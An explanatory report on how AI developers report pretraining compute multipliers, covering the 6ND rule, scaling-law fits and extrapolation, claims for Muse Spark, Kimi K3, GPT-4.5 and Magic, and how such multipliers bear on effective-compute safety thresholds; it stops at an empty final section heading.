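# Pretraining efficiency claims for frontier multimodal reasoning models: how developers report them and how they can be checked

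## What it means to reach the same capability with less compute

A pretraining efficiency claim is a claim that a new way of training an AI model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than an older way. Developers usually report it as a single ratio between the two amounts of computation, like the factor of more than ten in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). The ratio comes from curves that relate a model's prediction error to the computation used in training, and its size depends on the shape of those curves as much as on the gap between them.

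### Pretraining and the stages after it

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and an optimizer adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to improve its predictions. The loss, which measures how bad the predictions are, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Multimodal models also learn from images, audio or video, often with the same objective. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues encoded small images as 256 or 1,024 tokens each and trained the same kind of network to predict them in order.

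Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into a product through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that score well), or both. A reasoning model is one that post-training has taught to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Base models have had no post-training, and their answers depend heavily on how a prompt is worded, so tests of those answers are unreliable. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives this unreliability as the reason for comparing base models by loss.

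A claim about pretraining efficiency does not cover later training stages, which can use more compute than pretraining. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining the company's Beam model took under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. A "midtraining" stage then extended the model's context window to a million tokens. The main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, so it took more chip time than pretraining.

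### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Few developers publish an exact count, so most comparisons rest on an approximation, the 6ND rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

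In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens processed in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much compute as the prediction, or 4 more FLOP per parameter per token.

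In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters active for each token. Such a model splits many of its layers into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in total, but its router picks 8 of 256 experts in each such layer, so only 23.4 billion parameters are active for any one token. It trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would make the estimate about 21 times as large. D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. Beam's training data held only 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and the model processed some of them several times.

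The 6ND rule omits some of the training run's arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, and the part of attention whose compute grows with context length. For dense models (those without experts), the error is small. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports full operation counts for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and these are between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. Long contexts widen the gap, and outsiders often cannot correct for it. Magic used plain 6ND for every model it compared because some developers do not publish the sequence lengths they trained on.

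Compute used outside the run can matter far more. 6ND leaves out failed attempts, the experiments that led to the recipe, and the compute behind any training data that another model wrote. The omitted compute can be especially large in distillation, where a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That 3% does not include training the teacher, which had to happen first.

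### The scaling law

Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a curve fitted to that pattern. A common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

- L(C) is the loss that a recipe reaches with training compute C.
- E is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains however much compute goes in. Text is partly unpredictable, and E estimates how much.
- A is a positive coefficient that sets how high the curve sits above the floor. Its numerical value depends on the units of C.
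- α is the exponent, a small positive number that sets how fast the remaining loss, L − E, shrinks as compute grows.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version with no floor and found α ≈ 0.05 for text, so doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. Henighan and colleagues included a floor and found exponents of about 0.10 for images of 32 by 32 pixels and 0.14 for video.

Using a curve in C alone means assuming that the developer has divided the compute well between a larger model and more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best division and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, which became the rule of thumb. Many developers now deliberately use far more tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains,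 such over-training yields a small model that is cheap to run, but its loss is higher than the same training compute could have achieved.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Bits per byte removes most of this problem. It is the total loss over a text, divided by the number of bytes in the text and by ln 2.

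### The compute multiplier

On a graph of loss against training compute, each recipe is a falling curve, and the better recipe's curve lies below and to the left. The vertical distance between the curves is the improvement in loss at equal compute, and the horizontal distance is the saving in compute at equal loss. On the usual logarithmic compute axis, the horizontal distance corresponds to a ratio called the compute multiplier. This is the compute the baseline recipe needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new recipe needs to reach the same loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) defines the multiplier this way, using both fitted curves to find the compute that corresponds to a given loss.

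Let the baseline have coefficient A1 and the new recipe A2, with the same E and α for both. They reach the same loss when

E + A1 · C1^(−α) = E + A2 · C2^(−α)

The floor cancels, and rearranging gives

C1 / C2 = (A1 / A2)^(1/α)

The right-hand side does not depend on C, so a single multiplier describes the difference between the recipes at every scale. Because α is small, 1/α is large, and modest differences in loss correspond to large ratios of compute.

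The compute multiplier depends strongly on α. Suppose E = 0 and the new recipe's loss is 10.9% lower than the baseline's at equal compute, so that A1/A2 = 1/0.891, or about 1.122. If α = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.122 to the 20th power, or about 10. If α = 0.1, it is 1.122 to the 10th power, or about 3.2. Readers therefore need to know α to calculate the multiplier from the loss reduction, or the reverse.

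A floor above zero changes the sum, because compute acts only on the part of the loss above it. Take round numbers: a baseline loss of 2.00, a new loss of 1.782 (again 10.9% lower), and E = 1. The remaining loss falls from 1.00 to 0.782, a drop of 22%, and with α = 0.1 the multiplier becomes 11.7 instead of 3.2. In practice E and α do not move independently, since both have to fit the same measurements, and a higher floor goes with a higher exponent. Three pairs of values give a curve with the same steepness at a loss of 2.00:

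| Floor E | Exponent α | Multiplier for a 10.9% lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 11.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 17.5 |

The choice of floor can matter for the large improvements that developers announce, though it hardly matters for small ones. Nobody can observe the floor directly, so it has to be estimated. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69 for their text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for various collections of web text and uses 1.9.

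### When the multiplier changes with scale

If the two exponents differ, the curves are no longer parallel. The multiplier at baseline compute C is then

(A1 / A2)^(1/α2) · C^(1 − α1/α2)

and it grows with scale whenever the new recipe has the larger exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured a clear case. They trained transformers, the network design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that works through a text one token at a time, and fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.067. At a remaining loss of 3.4 the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute, and at a remaining loss of 2.5 it needed 29 times. With those exponents every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the multiplier. They accordingly treat the gain as a function of compute and keep the word "multiplier" for its value at one chosen point.

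Recent changes to the transformer can show the same pattern, though less dramatically. Chen and colleagues added layers to a model partway through training and found a multiplier of 1.55 over a standard transformer at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21. They project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, which is closer to a frontier model's budget and about 8,000 times the compute of their largest run. A multiplier quoted without a scale is therefore incomplete, unless there is good evidence that the curves are parallel.

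*LeRoPE* (2026), which proposes letting the model learn how it encodes word order, reports that the standard method needs 3.4% more compute to match it, a multiplier of 1.034. Chen and colleagues put the multiplier for Muon, a newer optimizer, at 1.4. If gains multiplied cleanly, a tenfold saving would take seven the size of Muon's or about 69 the size of LeRoPE's. Claims of tenfold savings therefore tend to concern whole training recipes, including the data.

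### Savings that are not compute multipliers

A developer can make a model cheaper to train or to use without moving either curve.

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. Reflection AI reports 21% for Beam's pretraining. Raising that to 42% would halve the chip-hours, but the run would still use the same number of FLOP and the multiplier would not change. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Flash Attention, which reorganizes the attention calculation to save time and energy without changing the FLOP count. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses the term "logical compute" for the C of the scaling law, to distinguish it from the physical resources that deliver it.

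Efficiency gains announced in dollars combine the effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. Cheaper chips lower the cost of training with both old and new methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the two effects as FLOP per dollar, which is a property of hardware, and performance per FLOP, which is a property of the training method.

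Compute savings after training are separate from pretraining efficiency. Meta describes "thought compression", in which a penalty on thinking time during reinforcement learning led Muse Spark to solve problems with fewer tokens, and presents it separately from the pretraining result. According to its report, Beam uses three to four times less inference compute (the compute spent on answering) than many models of its class, but that figure does not show how much compute its pretraining used. Improving one kind of efficiency can worsen the other, since over-training uses extra pretraining compute to reduce the compute needed for answers.

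Prices are the least direct measure of training compute, because what a company charges per token reflects its margins and competitors as well as its costs. Yet estimates from prices and estimates from training compute are both called "algorithmic progress." *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three such figures, with halving times between six and eight months. One measures the training compute needed for a fixed performance. Another starts from the prices of open models and divides out the falling cost of hardware. The similar halving times are not evidence that these figures measure the same thing.

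### A claim about a recipe and a claim about a run

"Ten times less compute than the old model" can mean that the new training recipe would need a tenth of the compute to match the old model, or that the company trained the model it released with a tenth of the compute. Meta's claim about Muse Spark is about the recipe, since it rests on curves fitted to small models. The released model could still have taken more compute than its predecessor, because a developer with a better recipe may choose to train a better model rather than use less compute.

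A comparison between finished runs reflects every difference between them, not just pretraining efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. The gap is better explained by different choices at the two companies than by a month of progress in training recipes, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. One of those choices is post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so a finished model can catch up with a rival without any improvement in its pretraining.

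Over-training alone can produce an apparent saving. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with half the compute. (This is well outside the formula's tested range, so the factor of two is only indicative.) Comparing the two runs would therefore give a multiplier of 2, even though the recipes are identical. The smaller model takes less compute to run, so enough use would make up for the extra compute spent on training.

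The choice of baseline matters just as much. The largest model that Chen and colleagues trained, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with roughly 20 times less compute. Against a standard transformer trained in their own setup, the same model's advantage was the factor of 1.8 given above. Both figures are correct, but the 20-fold figure also reflects much of what the field has learned since GPT-3 was trained in 2020, while the factor of 1.8 isolates the change they proposed.

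### Effective compute

A run's effective compute is the amount of compute a reference recipe would have needed for the same result. It equals the run's physical compute times its recipe's multiplier, so a run of 10^24 FLOP with a recipe ten times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute in pretraining is growing more than tenfold a year, from larger compute budgets and better methods combined.

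Annual rates of efficiency growth depend on scale and baseline because the multipliers used to calculate them do. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasingly large compute budgets. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary dense transformers, so the same models show no growth against the second baseline.

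Forecasters track effective compute because it combines bigger compute budgets and better training recipes in one measure, which they can extrapolate and relate to capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does this for the length of the tasks that models can complete. Efficiency also affects who can build a given model, since a recipe that needs a tenth of the compute lets developers with a tenth of the chips reach the same capability.

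## What developers have announced and what they left out

Developers usually announce a compute multiplier in a sentence or two of a launch post. Meta did so for Muse Spark in April 2026, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI did so for Kimi K3 in July. OpenAI made a similar statement about GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The three statements differ in what they compare and in how much the developer published alongside them.

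### Meta's claim about Muse Spark

Meta's launch post of 8 April 2026 has two short paragraphs on pretraining. Over the previous nine months, the company had rebuilt its pretraining stack, changing the model architecture, optimization and data selection. To evaluate the new recipe, it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the training FLOP needed to reach a specific level of performance. Meta concluded that the new recipe could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". It added that the improvement makes Muse Spark "significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison", but it gave no number for this second claim and did not name the models in that sentence.

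The procedure is standard, and counting in FLOP means that cheaper chips and better utilization don't affect the result. But "over an order of magnitude" gives only a lower bound, and the text of the post includes none of the numbers needed to recalculate the result.

Meta does not name the measure of performance. It could be loss on held-out text, loss on images or scores on a set of benchmarks, and a recipe can gain much more on one than on another. Magic, for example, reports that its recipe's advantage over Kimi K2 is 31-fold on private code and 58-fold on worked mathematics problems. Meta also leaves out the performance level at which it calculated the ratio, the fitted coefficients and the sizes of the small models. Without the sizes, outsiders cannot tell how far Meta extrapolated the curve. Meta's 2025 figures for Maverick are 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion tokens,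 or roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. If the largest of the small models used 10^21 FLOP, Meta would have to extrapolate the new recipe's curve to about 200 times that compute to reach a tenth of Maverick's.

It is also unclear how Meta represented Maverick in the comparison. Meta could have trained models at several small sizes with Maverick's recipe and compared their scaling curve with the new recipe's. Or it could have taken the finished Maverick as a single point and calculated how much compute the new recipe would need to match it. Meta probably had to use single points for other companies' base models, since it does not have their full recipes.

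If Meta used the finished Maverick, over-training may have inflated the ratio, since the model processed nearly 1,300 tokens per active parameter. Distillation could have made the ratio too low, because Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. If the comparison left out Behemoth's compute, it understated the compute used to produce Maverick's capabilities.

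*Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed at launch. Meta's post also has no token count or compute figure for the run that produced the model.

### How the claim was misread

Fortune (2026) stayed close to Meta's wording, reporting that the company's advances allow it to reach the same capabilities with less compute. Other accounts of the launch turned Meta's claim about a recipe into a claim about the released model. Bowling (2026), in *Meta's Muse Spark Does More With Less*, wrote that Meta "just trained a smarter model on a tenth of the compute" and connected this to the price of AI tools for small businesses. VentureBeat applied the figure to Muse Spark's reasoning and attributed the saving to "thought compression", a term Meta uses in its account of reinforcement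 learning and which has no bearing on pretraining compute.

Meta's figure is for a model it never released, which it trained with the new recipe only until it matched Maverick. Muse Spark is much stronger than that model. According to *Life After Llama*, it ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores. The post doesn't indicate how much compute Meta used to reach that level.

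A rough calculation suggests that the April model used far more than a tenth of Maverick's training compute. A tenth would be about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta has not given the April model's size, but its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 42 billion active parameters for the weights released in October. At that size, 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP would cover about 0.9 trillion training tokens. Developers of comparable models use many times more. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), for example, reports 15.5 trillion. The April model may have been smaller than the October one, which is a later version (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026), but it would have to be several times smaller for the popular one-tenth reading to be plausible.

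### Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3

Moonshot, which publishes under the name Kimi, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In the launch post, it reports "an approximate 2.5× improvement in overall scaling efficiency compared to Kimi K2", the model it had released a year earlier. It attributes the improvement to three changes to the architecture and to refined training and data recipes.

- Kimi Delta Attention replaces ordinary attention in three of every four layers. Ordinary attention keeps a record of every earlier token and consults all of them, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. The new layers compress what came before into a state of fixed size, and their compute grows only in proportion to length.
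- Attention Residuals change how information passes up through the network. In a standard transformer each layer adds its output to a running sum, in which early contributions get mixed together. K3 groups its 93 layers into blocks of about 12 and lets each layer choose how much to take from each earlier block.
- A sparser mixture of experts sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. The model shrinks the token's representation by half before the experts work on it, which keeps the traffic between chips down.

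"Scaling efficiency" is not a standard term. Moonshot defined it eleven days later in *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day"), the statement that accompanied the model's weights. It explains the figure as about 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute, in the compute-optimal sense. Intelligence has no unit, so the figure is most naturally read as a compute multiplier, meaning that the K3 recipe needs about 40% of the compute that the K2 recipe needs for the same performance. "Compute-optimal" implies that Moonshot divided compute well between parameters and tokens for both recipes. That would keep over-training from affecting the ratio, whereas Meta's wording leaves that possibility open.

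The supporting evidence is in Moonshot's 47-page technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). A newsletter summary of the report by arxiviq, also titled *Kimi K3*, attributes the 2.5 figure to fitted scaling-law curves. Neither the report's abstract nor the launch post's statement of the claim specifies the loss or benchmark behind the figure.

How Moonshot counted compute could also affect the result. Kimi Delta Attention reduces the attention compute that the 6ND rule omits, so K3's saving would appear only in a full operation count. The difference is probably small for most of pretraining, since Moonshot began with texts of 8,000 tokens and lengthened them to a million only in the later stages.

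The multiplier covers every change between the two models. Moonshot attributes the gain jointly to architecture, data and training recipe and does not fully isolate the contribution of Attention Residuals, as the Chinese technology site Leiphone points out in *Kimi K3 发布 47 页技术报告，最有价值的创新点是这些* ("Kimi K3 releases a 47-page technical report: these are its most valuable innovations"). A competitor who copies the published architecture therefore cannot know how much of the 2.5-fold gain to expect.

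Moonshot also did not disclose the number or type of chips, the total number of training tokens or the GPU hours, according to Tencent Tech's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* ("Understanding Kimi K3's pretraining"). The token count is the only missing input for a 6ND estimate of training compute, because K3's 104.2 billion active parameters are public. Each trillion tokens requires about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Magic puts K2's total at 2.95 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 very probably took more compute to train than K2, even though it is the more efficient model. It would have used less only if it trained on fewer than about 4.7 trillion tokens, and with K2's 15.5 trillion it would have used 3.3 times as much.

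Anyone can download K3's weights, but Moonshot has not published all of the training data, the reward models or the full training pipeline, according to Xu Youyang's *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (2026) ("Beyond a million tokens, Kimi K3 learns to pause"). The released weights may not include the base model either. In September, Magic set out to test each developer's latest open base model and used K2 for Moonshot, although K3's weights had been public for six weeks.

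### Muse Wonder and GPT-4.5

Meta released its next series of models on 12 October 2026. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), it says the release builds on the approach to "predictable, rigorous scaling" that it outlined for Muse Spark, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Meta trained the models at Prometheus, a data center with about a gigawatt of power capacity. It describes their base models as larger and stronger, and credits them with better results on unfamiliar tasks. Meta gives no new multiplier in the passage on scaling.

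The release is consistent with Meta's April statement, which called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder" and mentioned larger models in development. Meta used its better recipe to train bigger models rather than to reduce compute. But the post is not enough to confirm the factor of ten, because a stronger base model could come from a better recipe, more compute or both, and Meta quantifies neither. The gigawatt figure is the site's power capacity, and a training run may use only part of a site for a few weeks or months.

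The first version of GPT-4.5's system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a release, described the model as the company's largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". OpenAI soon replaced the document with a version that lacked this sentence. The sentence does not specify whether "computational efficiency" refers to the compute used to train a model or to run it. If it means training, GPT-4.5 is another case in which a large efficiency gain went with a larger model. OpenAI withdrew the sentence without publishing anything to support it, so the figure is better treated as a past claim than as a measurement.

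### How the baseline sets the number

Magic writes that Muse Spark and Kimi K3 "indicate" gains of 3.3x and 2.5x over Kimi K2. The K3 figure is Moonshot's own. Magic does not explain how it got the Muse Spark figure. It probably derived it from what Meta published, since Meta had not yet released weights that Magic could have used to measure the loss.

If the figures from Meta, Magic and Moonshot refer to similar measures and scales, they can be compared by division. The Muse Spark recipe is over 10 times as efficient as Maverick's and 3.3 times as efficient as K2's, so K2's recipe is over 3 times as efficient as Maverick's. Moonshot could then have announced a gain of more than 7 times if it had compared K3 with Maverick, while Meta's gain would have been about 1.3 times if it had waited until July and compared Muse Spark with K3. Nobody has shown that the three companies measured the same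 thing, but even rough agreement would mean that the choice of baseline changes the headline figure more than most of the technical changes do.

Meta released Maverick in April 2025, three months before Moonshot released K2. That is too short a time to explain the gap between them, since a threefold improvement every three months would be 81-fold in a year, far beyond any estimate of the field's progress. Maverick's recipe was probably inefficient for its time. The halving times of six to eight months given earlier correspond to gains of 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. Moonshot's figure of 2.5 over twelve months is close to that range. Meta's "over 10" over a similar period is well above it, probably because part of the gain came from catching up with other developers.

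Meta did have a technical reason to choose Maverick. A developer knows its own previous recipe in full and can rerun it at any size, but it sees only the finished weights of a competitor's model. Its own last model is therefore the easiest to compare against properly, and the comparison shows the company how much nine months of work achieved. It is less useful to anyone who wants to know how Meta compares with its competitors. The two kinds of comparison can give very different figures. Magic reports that its newest recipe is 505 times as efficient as the one it used in late 2024, but it put the comparison with open-weight competitors, ">10x", in the title of its page.

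### The claims side by side

The table shows what each developer disclosed about its multiplier. It includes Magic's claim for contrast, because Magic states which measure it used and how much compute its runs took.

| Claim | Baseline | Measure | Scale tested | Compute disclosed | Data disclosed | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 2026: over 10x | Llama 4 Maverick | "A specific level of performance", not named | "Small models", sizes not given | No | No | Version 1.2 only, since October 2026 |
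| Kimi K3, July 2026: about 2.5x | Kimi K2 | "Overall scaling efficiency", compute-optimal; loss or benchmark not named in the post or abstract | Fitted curves in the technical report; sizes not given in the post or abstract | No, but active parameters are public | No token count; training data not fully public | Yes, though apparently not the base model |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025: over 10x (later removed) | GPT-4 | "Computational efficiency", not defined | Not given | No | Broad categories only | No |
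| Magic, September 2026: over 10x | Leading open-weight base models | Bits per byte on held-out data | Runs of up to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes, by the 6ND rule | No | No |

No model in the table has both disclosed compute and public weights. Outsiders know how much compute Magic's model used but cannot measure its performance. They can test Kimi K3 but do not know how much compute its training took.

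### Why developers withhold the details

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its March 2023 technical report, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

Developers have a competitive reason to withhold the details of efficiency gains. A recipe that cuts compute by 90% is very valuable to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and competitors can copy most of it once they know what it is. By announcing only the multiplier, a developer can impress investors and recruits without revealing the method. There is also a safety reason, since a published recipe would make a capable model cheaper for everyone, including people who would misuse it.

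Neither reason explains everything that developers leave out. Moonshot published K3's architecture, its optimizer and some of the training software, which are the parts a competitor would most want to copy. It did not disclose the token count or the chips it used. Those details would be of little help to a competitor trying to build K3, but they would reveal what the model cost and what hardware Moonshot has. The hardware is a sensitive subject for a Chinese company while the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Tencent Tech can only guess that Moonshot has thousands of chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation but no large installation of the newer GB200 systems.

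Disclosing training data also carries a legal risk. Authors sued Meta in 2023 over the use of their books to train its Llama models, and a detailed list of sources could help future plaintiffs. This may be one reason all four rows of the table contain little about training data, even where the developer has been open about other things.

A developer can disclose how much compute it used for training without revealing much else. Magic's list of training runs gives the product 6ND for its own models but leaves the columns for parameters (N) and tokens (D) blank. Readers can see that the largest run of the current recipe took 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, but they cannot work out the model's size or the amount of data from that number. Meta could publish the same kind of figure for Muse Spark without revealing anything about its architecture, and this would clear up the misreading that Muse Spark used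 about a tenth of Maverick's compute.

### Why the numbers matter for safety policy

Some safety rules use effective compute, so they depend on the multiplier. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must test its models for dangerous capabilities, originally required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute in risk-relevant domains had increased fourfold, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements after pretraining.

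Kimi K3 shows how the multiplier can change the outcome of such a rule, though Moonshot is not bound by Anthropic's policy. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, its physical compute would be 3.3 times K2's. That is below a threshold of four, so a rule that counted only physical FLOP would not require a full assessment. Multiplying by the 2.5 for the better recipe gives an effective compute of 8.2 times K2's, which would require one.

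The same sensitivity makes the rule hard for outsiders to check. The developer calculates its own multiplier from curves it does not publish, and the result determines whether it has to stop and test. At 3.3 times the physical compute, an estimated multiplier of 1.2 leaves the model just under the threshold and an estimate of 1.3 puts it over. The choice of test data can easily cause a difference of that size. The developer also has conflicting incentives, because a high multiplier makes a good announcement but brings forward an expensive assessment. If it published the multiplier used for the safety decision next to the one in the launch post, readers could at least see any difference between them.

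Laws that apply above a fixed number of training FLOP are simpler to enforce because they need no multiplier, but every improvement in training recipes lets developers reach a given capability with fewer FLOP, so more capable models can fall below the threshold. If a recipe is ten times as efficient as the one lawmakers had in mind, a model that would have taken 10^25 FLOP takes 10^24. Whoever sets or revises such a threshold needs to know whether the true factor is 10 or 3, and the published evidence for Muse Spark is not enough to tell.

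## Developers' own evidence: curves fitted to small models

Meta calculated its multiplier from small models, which is the standard method. Comparing the recipes directly would require training both the old and the new one at full size until they reached the same loss, so the company would have to pay for a second large run. Small runs need far less compute. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that one run at a billion parameters then uses as much compute as about 1,000 runs at 34 million or 65,000 at 4 million.

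### From small runs to a multiplier

1. The developer chooses a "ladder" of model sizes and token budgets. A common design fixes several compute budgets and trains models of different sizes at each, so that a larger model gets fewer tokens.
2. It tunes the runs, because the best learning rate, batch size and other settings (hyperparameters) change with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues tuned every architecture they compared separately, since badly scaled settings can make a good design look poor.
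3. It trains the models and measures their loss on held-out data, which the models did not see in training.
4. It fits a curve. The most widely used procedure comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who wrote loss as a floor plus one term that shrinks with parameters and another that shrinks with tokens. A program starts from many guesses at the five coefficients, improves each guess step by step, and keeps the set that best matches the measured losses.
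5. It inverts the curve at the baseline's loss ℓ to find the compute the new recipe needs: C = (A / (ℓ − E))^(1/α).
6. It divides the baseline's compute by that figure.

Suppose the old recipe needed 3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.1. The new recipe's largest small run used 10^21 FLOP and reached 2.3, and the fitted curve has a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.15. To reach 2.1, the loss above the floor has to fall from 0.5 to 0.3, which takes (0.5/0.3)^(1/0.15), or about 30 times as much compute. The new recipe would then need 3 × 10^22 FLOP, giving a multiplier of 10, although nobody has trained a model with the new recipe using that much compute. With the same floor, the multiplier would be 4.2 if the exponent were 0.12 and about 18 if it were 0.18.

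*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) is a published example of a comparison made within the tested range. Researchers trained four architectures at four sizes, using the same number of tokens for every architecture at a given size. They fitted a loss curve to each architecture, with its own coefficient and exponent but a shared floor of 0.72. Their new design matched a standard transformer's loss with 1.58 times less compute, averaged over the four sizes. The corresponding figure for Attention Residuals, which Kimi K3 uses, was 1.35.

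Random variation between runs could hide a very small efficiency gain but not a tenfold one. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports variation of about 0.1% of the final loss between runs with identical settings. If loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, that corresponds to about 2% of compute.

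The method works best when the two recipes share the same data, tuning effort and way of counting compute, and when the comparison stays inside the tested range. It can also predict accurately beyond that range. The open research project Marin registered a forecast before training the largest model in its Delphi series, a run of 10^23 FLOP. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of its final loss, according to the model card for marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. On the curve with an exponent of 0.05, an error of 0.2% in loss corresponds to an error of about 4% in compute.

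### Extrapolating past the largest run

Delphi's forecast was accurate, but a close fit to the small runs could not have shown in advance that it would be. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted curves to four ladders from earlier research using the usual procedure, then searched for other curves that matched the same small runs at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

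Some of that spread came from poor optimization, since the usual procedure did not find the best possible fit on any of the four ladders. Better optimization would not remove all of it. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of 75. Curves with different floors and exponents can be almost the same over the range of the small runs and diverge only at larger scales.

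A multiplier compares two curves, so errors common to both can cancel. Whether they do depends on whether the developer fits one floor for both curves or a separate floor for each. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the older one, "post-norm", appeared to perform better eventually, at scales beyond any they had tested. When they fitted one floor for both, the newer design, "pre-norm", still performed better at those scales. Their estimates of the floor also varied widely between independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. They conclude that comparisons are much more reliable near the scales tested than far from them.

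Standard error bars can hide this problem. In a simulation reported in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, 95% confidence intervals from ordinary regression contained the true results at larger scales only 61% of the time. The largest runs on the ladder provide most of the information about results at larger scales. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers remove those runs from fits for a later training stage, and the predictions for models of 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP get worse as they do.

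If Meta's largest small run used 10^21 FLOP, as in the earlier example, Meta had to extrapolate its curve about 200-fold in compute. Over a similar distance, the ambiguity on all four ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied was larger than the gain Meta announced. If the largest small run instead used 10^23 FLOP, the extrapolation would be only about twofold, and the claim would be much stronger.

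### Warm-up, tuning and the counting of parameters

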